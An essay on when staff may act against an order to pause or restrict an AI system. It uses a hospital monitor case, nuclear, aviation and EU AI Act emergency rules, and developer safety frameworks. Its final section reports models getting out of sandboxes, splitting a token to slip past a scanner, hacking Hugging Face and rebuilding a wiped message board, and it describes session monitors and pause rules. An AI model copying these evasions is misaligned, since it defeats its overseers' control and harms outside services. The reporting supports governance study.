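# Whether staff who deploy AI systems may override a decision to pause or restrict them

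## What a halt is, who orders it and who is bound by it

Organisations that use AI systems seldom have the final say on whether those systems run. The company that built a system, the user's own head office, a regulator or a military commander may have the power to suspend it. The people who work with the system every day sometimes want to keep using it after being told to stop, because they think the order is mistaken or expect the stop itself to hurt someone. Whether they may do so depends on who gave the order and how they resist it.

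Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that tracks the heart rate, breathing and blood pressure of thirty patients on a ward and alerts a nurse when one of them starts to deteriorate. At two in the morning, the company that built it tells every customer that a fault may be suppressing some alerts and that they must stop using the system until further notice. The screens still work. The ward has two nurses on duty, down from four before the hospital bought the system, and the senior nurse would rather have a faulty monitor than none.

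### The terms, and the ward's five options

The company's notice is a halt, meaning a binding decision to pause, restrict or shut down an AI system or one of its uses. If the company had only advised caution, the nurse could have weighed that warning and decided against it without disobeying an order. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly does not count the ability to warn, audit, publish a report or recommend a stop as control over an AI system.

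The overseer is whoever orders the halt. In this example the overseer is also the developer, the organisation that builds the system, but it could be a company's safety function, a regulator or a higher command. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and the term includes the staff who run it. The EU AI Act calls the developer a "provider". According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, the Act defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer as one that uses a system "under its authority".

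A company can move from one of these roles to another. Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law halts dangerous technology, notes that a company takes on the provider's obligations if it relabels or substantially modifies a "high-risk" system (the Act's category for systems under its stricter duties). A hospital whose engineers rewrote the software to get round a suspension might become responsible for the system as its provider.

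An override is any use that continues or resumes despite a halt, whether or not someone has permitted it. Much writing on AI uses the word in nearly the opposite sense, to mean a human stepping in against the machine. In Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, for instance, the attorney Arthur Sidney calls for "explicit override rights" inside US agencies, by which he means the right to halt a system or narrow its use.

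The ward can respond to the notice in five ways:

- It can comply, which means switching the system off and checking patients by hand.
- It can contest the halt, by asking the developer to withdraw it or by going to court. If someone who ranks above the overseer cancels the halt, that is an overruling. Lodging an objection does not in itself give anyone permission to carry on in the meantime.
- It can seek a waiver: written permission to continue, from someone with the power to grant it.
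- It can make an emergency departure, continuing on the spot without prior permission in order to prevent an immediate harm, and reporting it afterwards.
- It can evade the halt, by carrying on without permission and without a recognised emergency. Evasion often means moving the work to another system.

A nurse who leaves the screens on at two in the morning could be making an emergency departure or evading the halt, depending on whether a patient would be in immediate danger without the system and whether she reports what she did. The emergency is probably over once the hospital has found two more nurses, and a ward that keeps the system running after that needs a waiver.

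### Where the halt comes from

A halt binds some people and not others, and the price of ignoring it varies enormously. Both depend on the power behind it.

The developer in the hospital case is presumably relying on its contract, which binds the hospital as a customer. The contract binds the nurse only indirectly, because the hospital employs her and can tell her to follow it. A hospital that ignores the suspension risks losing its licence and being sued for damages, but this is a commercial matter unless a statute also applies. California's AI Transparency Act applies in one narrow case. As Perez describes it, a developer must revoke a customer's licence within ninety-six hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The customer must then stop using the system, and the state's Attorney General can sue to make it stop.

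The EU AI Act goes further by legally requiring deployers of high-risk systems to take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines those instructions as the information the provider supplies on, in particular, the system's intended purpose and proper use. A restriction that the developer writes into the instructions may therefore bind a European hospital by statute as well as by contract. The duty does not apply yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives its start date as 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on which annex of the Act covers the system.

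An employer's instruction binds only the employer's own people. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet strengthened security controls, but Perez notes that development continued. An engineer who ignored a pause like that would risk discipline or dismissal. The management that ordered it could also lift it, so an employer's halt is the easiest kind for those in charge to undo.

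Management is not always free to choose, however. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The overseer is then part of the deployer and has a legal duty to order the halt.

A regulator's order binds those it names, but its practical effect can spread much wider. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including American customers, whose access the directive did not restrict, according to Perez. By contrast, when the US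 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, its order directly bound the aircraft's operators, both US airlines everywhere and anyone flying it in US airspace.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider does not restrict or withdraw the model when the Commission requires it to.

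A military order binds everyone under the commander who gives it, and a soldier who disobeys a lawful order can be court-martialled. A software company cannot give soldiers orders. If it suspends its system, the suspension binds the ministry that signed the contract. A soldier whose developer and commander disagree about whether to keep using the system is therefore under orders only from the commander.

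Sidney argues that US agencies have not settled who may pause, question or suspend a tool once staff rely on it, and that procurement contracts decide whether an agency keeps any right to intervene. His piece is commentary and he surveys no contracts, but his point about them is plausible. An agency that never negotiated the right to stop a system, or to keep it running, will find out who holds that right only once there is a dispute.

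### Four questions about stopping, and one about continuing

Perez puts four questions to any arrangement for stopping a machine, and they are a good way to take the hospital's problem apart.

He uses the term "technical affordances" for what anyone can technically stop, including where a stop takes effect, how fast, and with what collateral harm. If the monitoring system runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut it off and the nurse has no decision to make. If the hospital runs its own copy, the notice has no effect until somebody on the ward acts on it.

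Rosenbacke and colleagues also separate the question of who may stop an AI system, under what conditions and against whose objection, from the technical matter of stopping it. They argue that a working off-switch protects little unless identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use it, and they call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Whoever receives a stop order must also be able to check that the sender has the authority to give it. Perez recounts a case in which an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The nurse faces a milder form of this problem, since a message that appears to come from the developer may be from someone else.

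The developer in the invented case says only that a fault *may* be suppressing alerts. That is weak evidence for a halt, but overseers often act on weak evidence and sometimes should. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause.

California rewrote its rules for petroleum refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's plant in Richmond. The new rules give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. The nurse knows how many staff she has and which patients are fragile, but the developer's notice gives her no way to bring this into the decision, even as a recommendation.

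Perez is concerned with the power to stop. A dispute over an override also depends on who may continue anyway, and until when. The stop rules for some older technologies specify both. On current British trains, a passenger alarm pulled at a platform applies the brakes. If it is pulled between stations, the train keeps moving, and the driver may continue as far as the next platform so that people can get off safely. The FAA's grounding order likewise let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". The hospital's notice says "stop" without specifying who may continue or until when, which leaves a nurse on a night shift to decide.

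### Why stopping is not always safe

An escalator is one of the simplest machines to stop. Perez uses it as his base case because anyone nearby can see the hazard, anyone may press the red button, and pressing it usually makes people safer. The law has to do little more than make the button easy to find and punish people who press it for fun.

A chemical plant is different because the running process controls material that is at high temperature, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. Cutting the power abruptly can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, which is what the shutdown was meant to prevent. So trained operators follow written procedures to shut the plant down in a set order. An automatic system of sensors and valves takes over if a reading crosses a threshold. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards a safe condition. Under American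 workplace law, even a court that halts an operation because of imminent danger must let the operator shut down "in a safe and orderly manner".

That sequence ends in a safe state, where people can leave a system stopped without the stop itself causing harm. The EU AI Act uses the term "safe state" in its rule on stop buttons but never defines it.

The Lac-Mégantic disaster shows that a stopped system can be unsafe if something must keep running to hold it still. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With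 the engine off, the air pressure leaked away. The train rolled downhill and derailed in the centre of the town, killing forty-seven people.

The ward has a similar hidden dependency. When four nurses worked the night shift, the ward could have switched off the monitor and gone back to working as it had before. The hospital then cut the shift to two because it had the system, and may have removed its own safe state without noticing. It can restore one by calling in staff, moving the most fragile patients to intensive care or setting fixed rounds, but each of these takes time, and an emergency departure from the halt is easiest to defend during that time. Stopping an AI agent creates a different kind of gap, because the tasks it has already scheduled and the instructions it has already sent remain. Someone has to find and close each of them before the stop is complete.

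### Two ways to be wrong

A deployer facing a halt can wrongly continue or wrongly stop, and guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely. Washington's transit authority once kept quiet about the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. After an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider, the authority ordered prominent signs for the buttons.

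Marking a stop button does not ensure that anyone will press it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. With AI, continuing too long seems to be a more common mistake than stopping too soon, since Perez found no stop of any kind in about four-fifths of the recorded incidents he analysed.

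The relevant comparison for the ward is between the faulty system and what the nurses can manage without it, since no perfect monitor is available. Suppose, for illustration, that two nurses would miss one deteriorating patient in ten with the faulty system and three in ten without it. Obeying the halt would then triple the number of missed patients. If the ward instead had four nurses, who would miss only one in twenty unaided, obeying the halt would cut the number in half.

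But nobody has both figures. The developer can estimate how often the fault hides an alert, perhaps from reports across hundreds of hospitals, but it doesn't know the ward's rota. The nurse knows the rota but not how bad the fault is, and she is likely to underestimate it. Perez cites research on automation bias, the tendency of human supervisors to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. A nurse who trusts a silent screen will walk the ward less often. The one-in-ten figure holds only if she keeps checking patients as though the screen might be wrong.

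The developer's and the hospital's incentives push their estimates further apart. If a developer suspends its product too readily, much of the burden falls on the wards, but if it suspends too late, it may be held responsible for every missed patient. A hospital that has already spent the savings from a smaller night shift has its own reasons to find the fault tolerable. A suspension notice that gave the estimated miss rate and a phone number would at least let the two sides combine what they know.

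## Acting against a halt in an emergency

If the developer does not answer its phone at two in the morning, the senior nurse has no time to contest the suspension or apply for a waiver. She can then legitimately keep the monitor running only through an emergency departure, and AI law gives her very little guidance on this. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies how people should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when they may restart the system.

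US regulators have rules for nuclear operators and pilots who must break a rule to keep people safe, and the EU AI Act has one for police who cannot wait for a judge's approval. None of these rules covers a hospital monitor, but together they suggest what a fair rule for the ward would look like.

### Nuclear plants

An American nuclear plant runs under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The licence and its technical specifications set out what operators must do when the plant falls outside its permitted limits, and sometimes they must shut it down. Nobody can write such instructions for every possible accident. In July 1982 the commissioners voted 5–0 to publish a proposed rule that would let a plant depart from its licence in an emergency, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (1982).

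The rule is now section 50.54(x) of title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. It lets the plant's licensee take "reasonable action" that departs from a licence condition or technical specification in an emergency. The action must be "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety", and it is allowed only if no action within the licence that would give "adequate or equivalent protection" is "immediately apparent".

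"Public health and safety" does not include the plant's lost revenue. A lawful alternative rules out a departure if it protects people adequately, even if breaking the rule would protect them slightly better. But the operator doesn't have to prove that no lawful alternative existed. It is enough that none was apparent at the time, even if an engineer thinks of one a week later.

The plant does not need the NRC's permission first, but under paragraph (y) at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. The NRC explained in a 2008 notice that this is the lowest-ranking person who may approve one. At a plant that has permanently closed, a certified fuel handler may also do so. A parallel rule in Part 53 of the same eCFR title extends the power to a "generally licensed reactor operator".

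A requirement for prior approval would be useless if the approver couldn't be reached in time. The same regulations address this by requiring a senior operator in the control room whenever the reactor is running, with a second operator at the controls. Approval therefore takes seconds, and a second person hears the reasoning before anyone acts on it. An organisation that copied the approval rule would need the staffing rule too.

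Paragraph (z) requires the plant to notify the NRC's Operations Center immediately of any event listed in section 50.72. An emergency serious enough to justify breaking the licence would very probably be on that list.

The rule separates protecting the public from two other reasons for continuing, one of which is national security. Paragraph (dd) allows a departure that is immediately needed for national security objectives, but a plant manager cannot decide alone that the country needs the electricity. Congress or the President must first have established a national security emergency, and the national command authority must have designated the objectives through the NRC.

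The other case is a pointless shutdown, where a temporary breach of the specifications would force a plant to shut down with no benefit to health or safety. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* leaves the decision to the regulator, which can choose not to enforce the requirement. This is closer to a waiver than to an emergency departure. A hospital that thinks a suspension is pointless, but could safely obey it, is in the same position and should ask for permission to keep using the system.

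### Pilots and drone operators

The rule for pilots gives one person more power. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR, title 14, section 91.3) makes the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in part 91 "to the extent required to meet that emergency", without anyone else's approval.

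The deviation may go only as far as the emergency requires, and last only as long as the emergency does. A pilot with smoke in the cabin may descend through an altitude that the rules would otherwise prohibit, but may not break an unrelated rule on the same flight.

The pilot must send a written report only if the Administrator, the head of the FAA, asks for one. This duty is much looser than the nuclear one, though air traffic control would often know about the emergency anyway. The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a chapter of its manual for pilots, is stricter about pilots who depart from a clearance, which is air traffic control's authorisation for a particular flight. They must notify the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance.

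The way pilots depart from a controller's instruction in an emergency is probably the most useful model for an AI halt. The pilot acts first, but must then get a new instruction from the controller that fits the situation. Controllers can move other aircraft out of the way, which the pilot can't do, and the pilot should act without their agreement for only minutes.

The eCFR's *In-flight emergency* rule gives a drone's remote pilot almost the same authority as a pilot on board, with the same duty to report on request, although the remote pilot is safely on the ground. The risk of dying from their own mistakes therefore can't be the whole reason pilots have this freedom. Both kinds of pilot control an aircraft that nobody else can steer in time. A nurse at a screen, or an engineer supervising an AI agent, may be in a similar position.

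### Police use of live biometric identification

The EU AI Act generally prohibits police from using AI to identify people in public places in real time from their faces or other bodily features. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions that member states may allow. Even under these exceptions, police ordinarily need prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding.

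According to the text published by the compliance firm Prighter, Article 5(3) lets police start without authorisation in "a duly justified situation of urgency" if they request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. The authority may grant authorisation only if objective evidence or clear indications satisfy it that the use is necessary and proportionate. The European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that police should keep urgent use to "the absolute minimum necessary" and explain why they could not ask earlier.

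If the authority refuses, police must immediately stop using the system and delete all the data, results and outputs from that use. For example, if officers start scanning a railway station at noon on Monday, apply that evening and are refused on Tuesday morning, they must switch the system off then and delete everything it captured from noon on Monday, along with any matches. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 35 Authorisation obligation* gives the only exception, which is for input that police lawfully acquired under another EU or national law. Police could presumably keep a suspect's photograph that was already on file, but they would have to delete the matches against it.

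If police must delete what they collected, they gain little by starting surveillance without a good reason. Deletion works here because much of the harm from surveillance lies in the information itself. On the ward, deletion would be a mistake. Even if the developer later decided that the nurse should have switched the monitor off, the hospital would still need the night's readings to treat the patients and to find out whether the fault had hidden any alerts. When staff wrongly keep a safety system running against a halt, the people responsible should stop the system but keep its records.

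Article 46 of the Act concerns urgent use of a high-risk system before its conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The comparison below omits Article 46 because the article's text has not yet been checked.

### A test for the ward

No single one of these rules contains every safeguard, but put together they give a reasonable six-part test. Here it is with the ward filled in:

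1. **Immediate harm.** Someone must be in danger now if the system stops. Thirty patients and two nurses may well meet this condition, while a backlog of paperwork wouldn't.
2. **No compliant alternative.** If the hospital can move the four most fragile patients to intensive care within minutes and two nurses can adequately watch the rest, the ward should do that and switch the monitor off.
3. **The smallest sufficient departure.** The nurse might keep the monitor on for the eight patients she cannot check often enough by hand, and not for all thirty.
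4. **A qualified person who approves.** This should be someone other than the person who wants to continue, if there is anyone else to ask.
5. **A prompt report.** The developer and the hospital's management should hear that night what the ward is doing and why.
6. **Later review.** Someone who didn't take the decision should examine it and be able to end the departure if it is still going on.

The rules differ most on the fourth part, whether someone else must approve the action. The nuclear rule requires a second licensed person's approval, the pilot decides alone, and police may begin without outside approval but need a binding decision afterwards. These differences seem to come from how quickly each must act and how easily each can reach someone else. A nuclear control room always has a senior operator, whereas a small aircraft may have only one pilot.

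It is not obvious who the qualified person on the ward would be. The senior nurse understands the patients but has not been trained in how a software fault might suppress alerts, while the developer's engineers understand the software but not the patients. An on-call doctor could probably judge the danger of stopping the system, and the hospital's technical staff could judge the fault as best they can. The hospital would have to name these people before the first suspension notice arrives, because otherwise whoever answers the phone at night will become the approver by default.

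The rules also differ on when the report is due. An immediate call takes a nuclear plant little effort and may bring help. Police get up to 24 hours because they have to prepare a reasoned request for a judge. Pilots have to report only on request, which would suit most AI systems badly because the overseer may have no way of noticing that a customer has kept using the system despite a halt. Without a required report, nobody can tell whether the customer was responding to an emergency or evading the halt.

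### A general rule and an order to stop this system

A serious objection to borrowing from these rules at all is that most of them let an operator suspend a standing rule, written in advance for ordinary conditions by someone who could not have foreseen tonight's emergency. A halt is usually an order about one particular system, from someone who has just learned something bad about it. The developer who sent the suspension notice may therefore know more about tonight's danger than the nurse does.

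A pilot's authority to deviate from rules in an emergency applies only in flight, and only to rules in one part of the aviation regulations. It would not obviously help an airline that wanted to fly a Boeing 737 MAX after the FAA had grounded the type, because the aircraft would be on the ground and the grounding would be a separate order.

The nuclear rule is harder to interpret. Paragraph (x) permits departures from licence conditions and technical specifications in an emergency, but it does not mention orders from the NRC. However, section 50.54 makes most of its own paragraphs conditions of every reactor's operating licence, and one of these, paragraph (h), subjects the licence to the NRC's orders. A lawyer could therefore argue that disobeying an order departs from a licence condition and so is permitted in an emergency. A plant's operator would be unwise to rely on this argument if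 the order addressed the same danger the operator was acting against.

Article 5(3) points fairly clearly the other way. In urgent cases, police may act without first getting the authorisation they generally need. But once the court has refused authorisation in their particular case, they must stop immediately, however urgent it is. The best counterexample is an air traffic clearance, which is a specific instruction to a specific flight. The pilot may still depart from it in an emergency, but must then go back to the controllers for a new one.

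So an operator probably needs a better reason to depart from a halt than from a standing rule, and in an emergency that reason should be something the developer didn't take into account. The nurse has such a reason if she continues because two people cannot check thirty patients by hand, which the developer didn't know when it wrote to every customer at once. Doubting that the fault is real is not a good reason, because the developer has already judged how dangerous it is, and she would be substituting her opinion for the developer's on the matter it knows best. Short staffing is not a good reason either if the developer has already considered it, for instance by saying in its notice that customers should stop immediately even where they are short of staff.

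The nuclear and aviation rules protect only the people they cover, so the nurse's legal rights still depend on her contract, her employer and national law. A hospital that wants its staff to have similar protection will have to write it into its policies and its agreement with the developer.

### How long a departure can last

An example with invented figures shows why the length of a departure matters so much. Suppose that switching the monitor off abruptly causes 0.3 expected serious injuries, so if ten similar wards did it, about three patients would be seriously hurt. Keeping the faulty monitor running causes 0.02 expected serious injuries an hour. Extra nurses can arrive in three hours, and the ward can then switch the monitor off safely.

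Running the system for three more hours leads to 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 expected injuries. That is much less than the 0.3 expected from stopping it immediately, so the delay is justified. If the ward keeps it running for 24 hours, the expected injuries rise to 24 × 0.02 = 0.48, and stopping it at the start would have been better.

The ward is justified in continuing to use the monitor only until the extra nurses arrive at hour three. Before then, stopping would lead to an expected 0.3 injuries. Once they arrive, stopping would lead to none in this example, while each further hour with the monitor adds another 0.02. The two options break even at 15 hours, since 15 × 0.02 = 0.3, but that figure only matters if no help can come sooner. If help were 24 hours away and nothing else could make the stop safer in the meantime, it would be better to stop abruptly at the start.

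Suppose the staff have underestimated the hourly risk fivefold, and the true figure is 0.1. The expected harm over three hours is then 0.3, so the departure is no better than an abrupt stop. If the extra nurses get stuck in traffic and arrive after six hours, the expected harm is 0.6, twice that of an abrupt stop. The staff would not realize this, because their own estimate for six hours would be only 0.12.

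A fivefold error is plausible, because the fault hides alerts and staff would see a quiet night if it were at its worst. The harm from stopping is also uncertain. If a sudden switch-off would really cause only 0.15 injuries, running the system for three hours at the true rate of 0.1 injuries an hour would do more harm than stopping it. Staff who want to keep a convenient system are likely both to overestimate the harm from stopping and to underestimate the harm from carrying on.

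One safeguard is to set an end time when the override begins. The approver could write down that the monitor will be switched off at five o'clock, when the extra nurses are due, and that anyone who wants to keep it on longer must make the case again. Checking the most fragile patients by hand until then also lowers the hourly risk.

### Why each unit shouldn't decide for itself

The discussion so far has concerned one ward, but the developer sent its notice to every customer. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg identified a problem with leaving such choices to many separate people, which they call the unilateralist's curse. If each member of a group can take an action that significantly affects the others, and each relies on personal judgement about what serves the common good, someone will take the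 action more often than is best for the group.

Whether a group obeys a halt depends on its most optimistic member. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty units receive a halt that all of them ought to obey. Each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to override it, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all twenty decide correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one wrongful override is about 64 percent. The halt will probably fail somewhere even though each unit is quite reliable. To bring the chance of any failure down to 5 percent, each unit's error rate would have to fall to about 0.26 percent, or one in 390.

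Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in these situations. The natural way to apply it to a halt is to require one central body to approve every override. If that body rejected nine out of ten wrongful requests, each unit's chance of a wrongful override would fall from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and the chance of at least one among the twenty units from 64 percent to about 10 percent.

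How much this matters depends on who is harmed. If one hospital wrongly keeps its monitor on, it endangers its own patients, but the halt still protects patients in the other nineteen. The expected number of wrongful overrides is one among the twenty hospitals, which is bad but does not defeat the whole halt. If the halt concerns an AI agent that is attacking other companies' computers, one unit that keeps it running may defeat the halt for everyone. The 64 percent figure is the relevant one in this second case, and the argument for central approval is much stronger there.

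The result also depends partly on the assumption that the wards err independently. Twenty wards that rely on the same misleading status page may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case where they always err together, the chance of any wrongful override falls back to 5 percent, but when one happens, all twenty wards override at once. A central approver who relies on the same page would not catch the mistake.

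The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as inherent to agents. A sensible unit can correct for it to some extent. If the nurse learns that nineteen other wards have switched their monitors off, she should ask whether her ward is really different or whether she is just the most optimistic of the twenty. A fact about the ward, such as its two-person night shift, would be a good reason to think it is different.

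*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends acting alone. It points out that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that the historical record does not support their principle. This counts against the principle as a general guide to life, but less so against central approval of overrides, where the overseer has already identified a danger and the unit wants to continue anyway.

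The best objection to central approval is more practical. Head office may not know what the ward's staff know, and it may not answer. If it takes three hours to answer and the ward must switch the system off while it waits, expected injuries are still the full 0.3 on the invented figures above, even if head office eventually approves the request. Head office staff who have never seen the ward may also refuse a request that anyone there would grant, and the calculation of wrongful overrides doesn't count that mistake.

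A workable rule can let a qualified person on the spot approve acting against a halt for the first few hours, as in a nuclear control room. The ward tells the overseer immediately and needs the overseer's agreement to continue for longer. If the overseer refuses, the ward stops as soon as it safely can. If one mistake could harm everyone, the overseer might reasonably allow no local approval, but then it has to keep someone on duty who can answer within minutes.

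## Overruling a halt inside a company

An engineer whose own employer pauses an AI system can get an objection to someone with the power to cancel the pause, usually the chief executive, within hours and without going to a court or regulator. A nurse who disagrees with a developer's suspension of a system can't do this, because nobody at the hospital has authority over the developer.

Overruling is also easy to misuse, because the executive who hears the objection is often responsible for the launch date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release. All three make that decision internally, and they differ mainly in who else can see it.

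### Who decides at the three developers

At OpenAI, a safety objection to a new model goes first to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from across the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the group recommends what safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The chief executive or a designee can approve or reject that advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

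The advisory group cannot order a halt, so a chief executive who goes ahead with a release against its recommendation is not overruling one. The leadership can also decide without the group, so an unfinished review cannot block a launch. An engineer who wants a pause lifted has to persuade the same chief executive.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, adds that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. The summary is weak evidence, but if it is right, OpenAI has fewer people whose main job is to object.

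By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open whether anyone must consult the group when a launch team and a safety team disagree.

OpenAI's rules on written records are firmer. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, the company documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, and must include the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Recording these conditions is useful in a dispute over an override. If the justification for releasing a model assumed that its sandbox, a closed environment, would contain it, and the model then escapes, an executive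 can't easily claim that the original approval still applies.

Anthropic has changed its arrangements over time. Under a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly made the final decision on whether to go ahead. They had to share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting on it. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously.

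Version 3.0 replaced that text in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. According to Anthropic, Version 3.2, which followed in April, lets the Trust request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This lets people with no stake in a launch get independent advice on the evidence, but it does not let them order a halt.

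Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets warning levels for dangerous capabilities, and the company draws up a response plan when a model reaches one. Under the February 2025 version, internal bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council review and approve that plan. Because their approval is required, these councils have more power than a group that only advises, but they are still part of Google. Version 3, from September 2025, extended safety reviews from public releases to some large internal deployments.

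The frameworks mostly cover decisions to train or release a model, with much less on stopping one that is already running. Under OpenAI's incident response plan for deployed models, an employee can escalate a concern, and response teams "take action to mitigate and contain incidents" if necessary. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic likewise promised internal procedures for pausing training and for restricting access to a deployed model in an emergency. Neither company specified in those passages who may order a halt or who may overrule it.

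### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its own work three times in 2026. The first pause concerned a model that can work on a single task for hours or days, which the company had let some staff use. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the test's public instructions asked for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox and posted the results to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised fragments that the scanner could not recognise and reassembled them later.

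OpenAI withdrew the model from its staff, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session, not just single actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) uses "we" throughout and does not name anyone who ordered or ended the pause.

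This is reasonable but not very strong evidence for a limited restart. OpenAI gave no catch rate, and it was OpenAI itself that judged everything the safeguards missed to be low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. The replays also tested the monitor on situations OpenAI already knew about. The company reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, which is more reassuring.

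OpenAI's new monitor can pause a session and alert the employee who started it, who may continue if the alarm was false. In effect, OpenAI has given its staff standing permission to override one kind of halt. This is an easy way to deal with false alarms, and the tool would soon become useless if staff couldn't dismiss them. But the employee who decides whether an alarm was false is also waiting for the results, and so has an incentive to continue.

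Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the second pause followed a much worse incident. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four unnamed services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer.

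Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used them to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards before proceeding. An exemption like this is hard to avoid, because a developer that stops everything cannot gather the evidence it needs to restart. But it also tempts people to describe ordinary work as small or safety-related.

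OpenAI restarted the research jobs one by one. Some resumed under new controls, while others waited until engineers had moved them to more secure environments, with safety and alignment work given priority. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI again did not name anyone who approved the restarts.

Whoever approves a restart needs to know that someone has fixed the cause. At OpenAI, a problem had already returned after a restart. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the company's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. At one point the company rebuilt a service the agents had been using and wiped the message board they had set up on it. The agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting.

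In August OpenAI also introduced its clearest rule for stopping an activity that is already running. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within thirty minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This is better than the rule for staff sessions because doubt leads to a stop. An engineer who wants the run to continue has to show that the alarm is false, not just that it might be. The research team presumably wants its run to finish, but two other teams are looking at the same alarm. OpenAI has not explained what happens if the three teams disagree, or who can restart the run afterwards.

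The third pause began on 20 September. OpenAI had by then replaced live internet access in training with a stored copy of web pages, but a model got outside it by exploiting a misconfigured network service. The Press Trust of India reported that the company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models but not for its less capable ones. OpenAI also made one exception for its most cyber-capable models, using teams of agents that ran on them to try to break out of the research environment so that it could find the weaknesses first.

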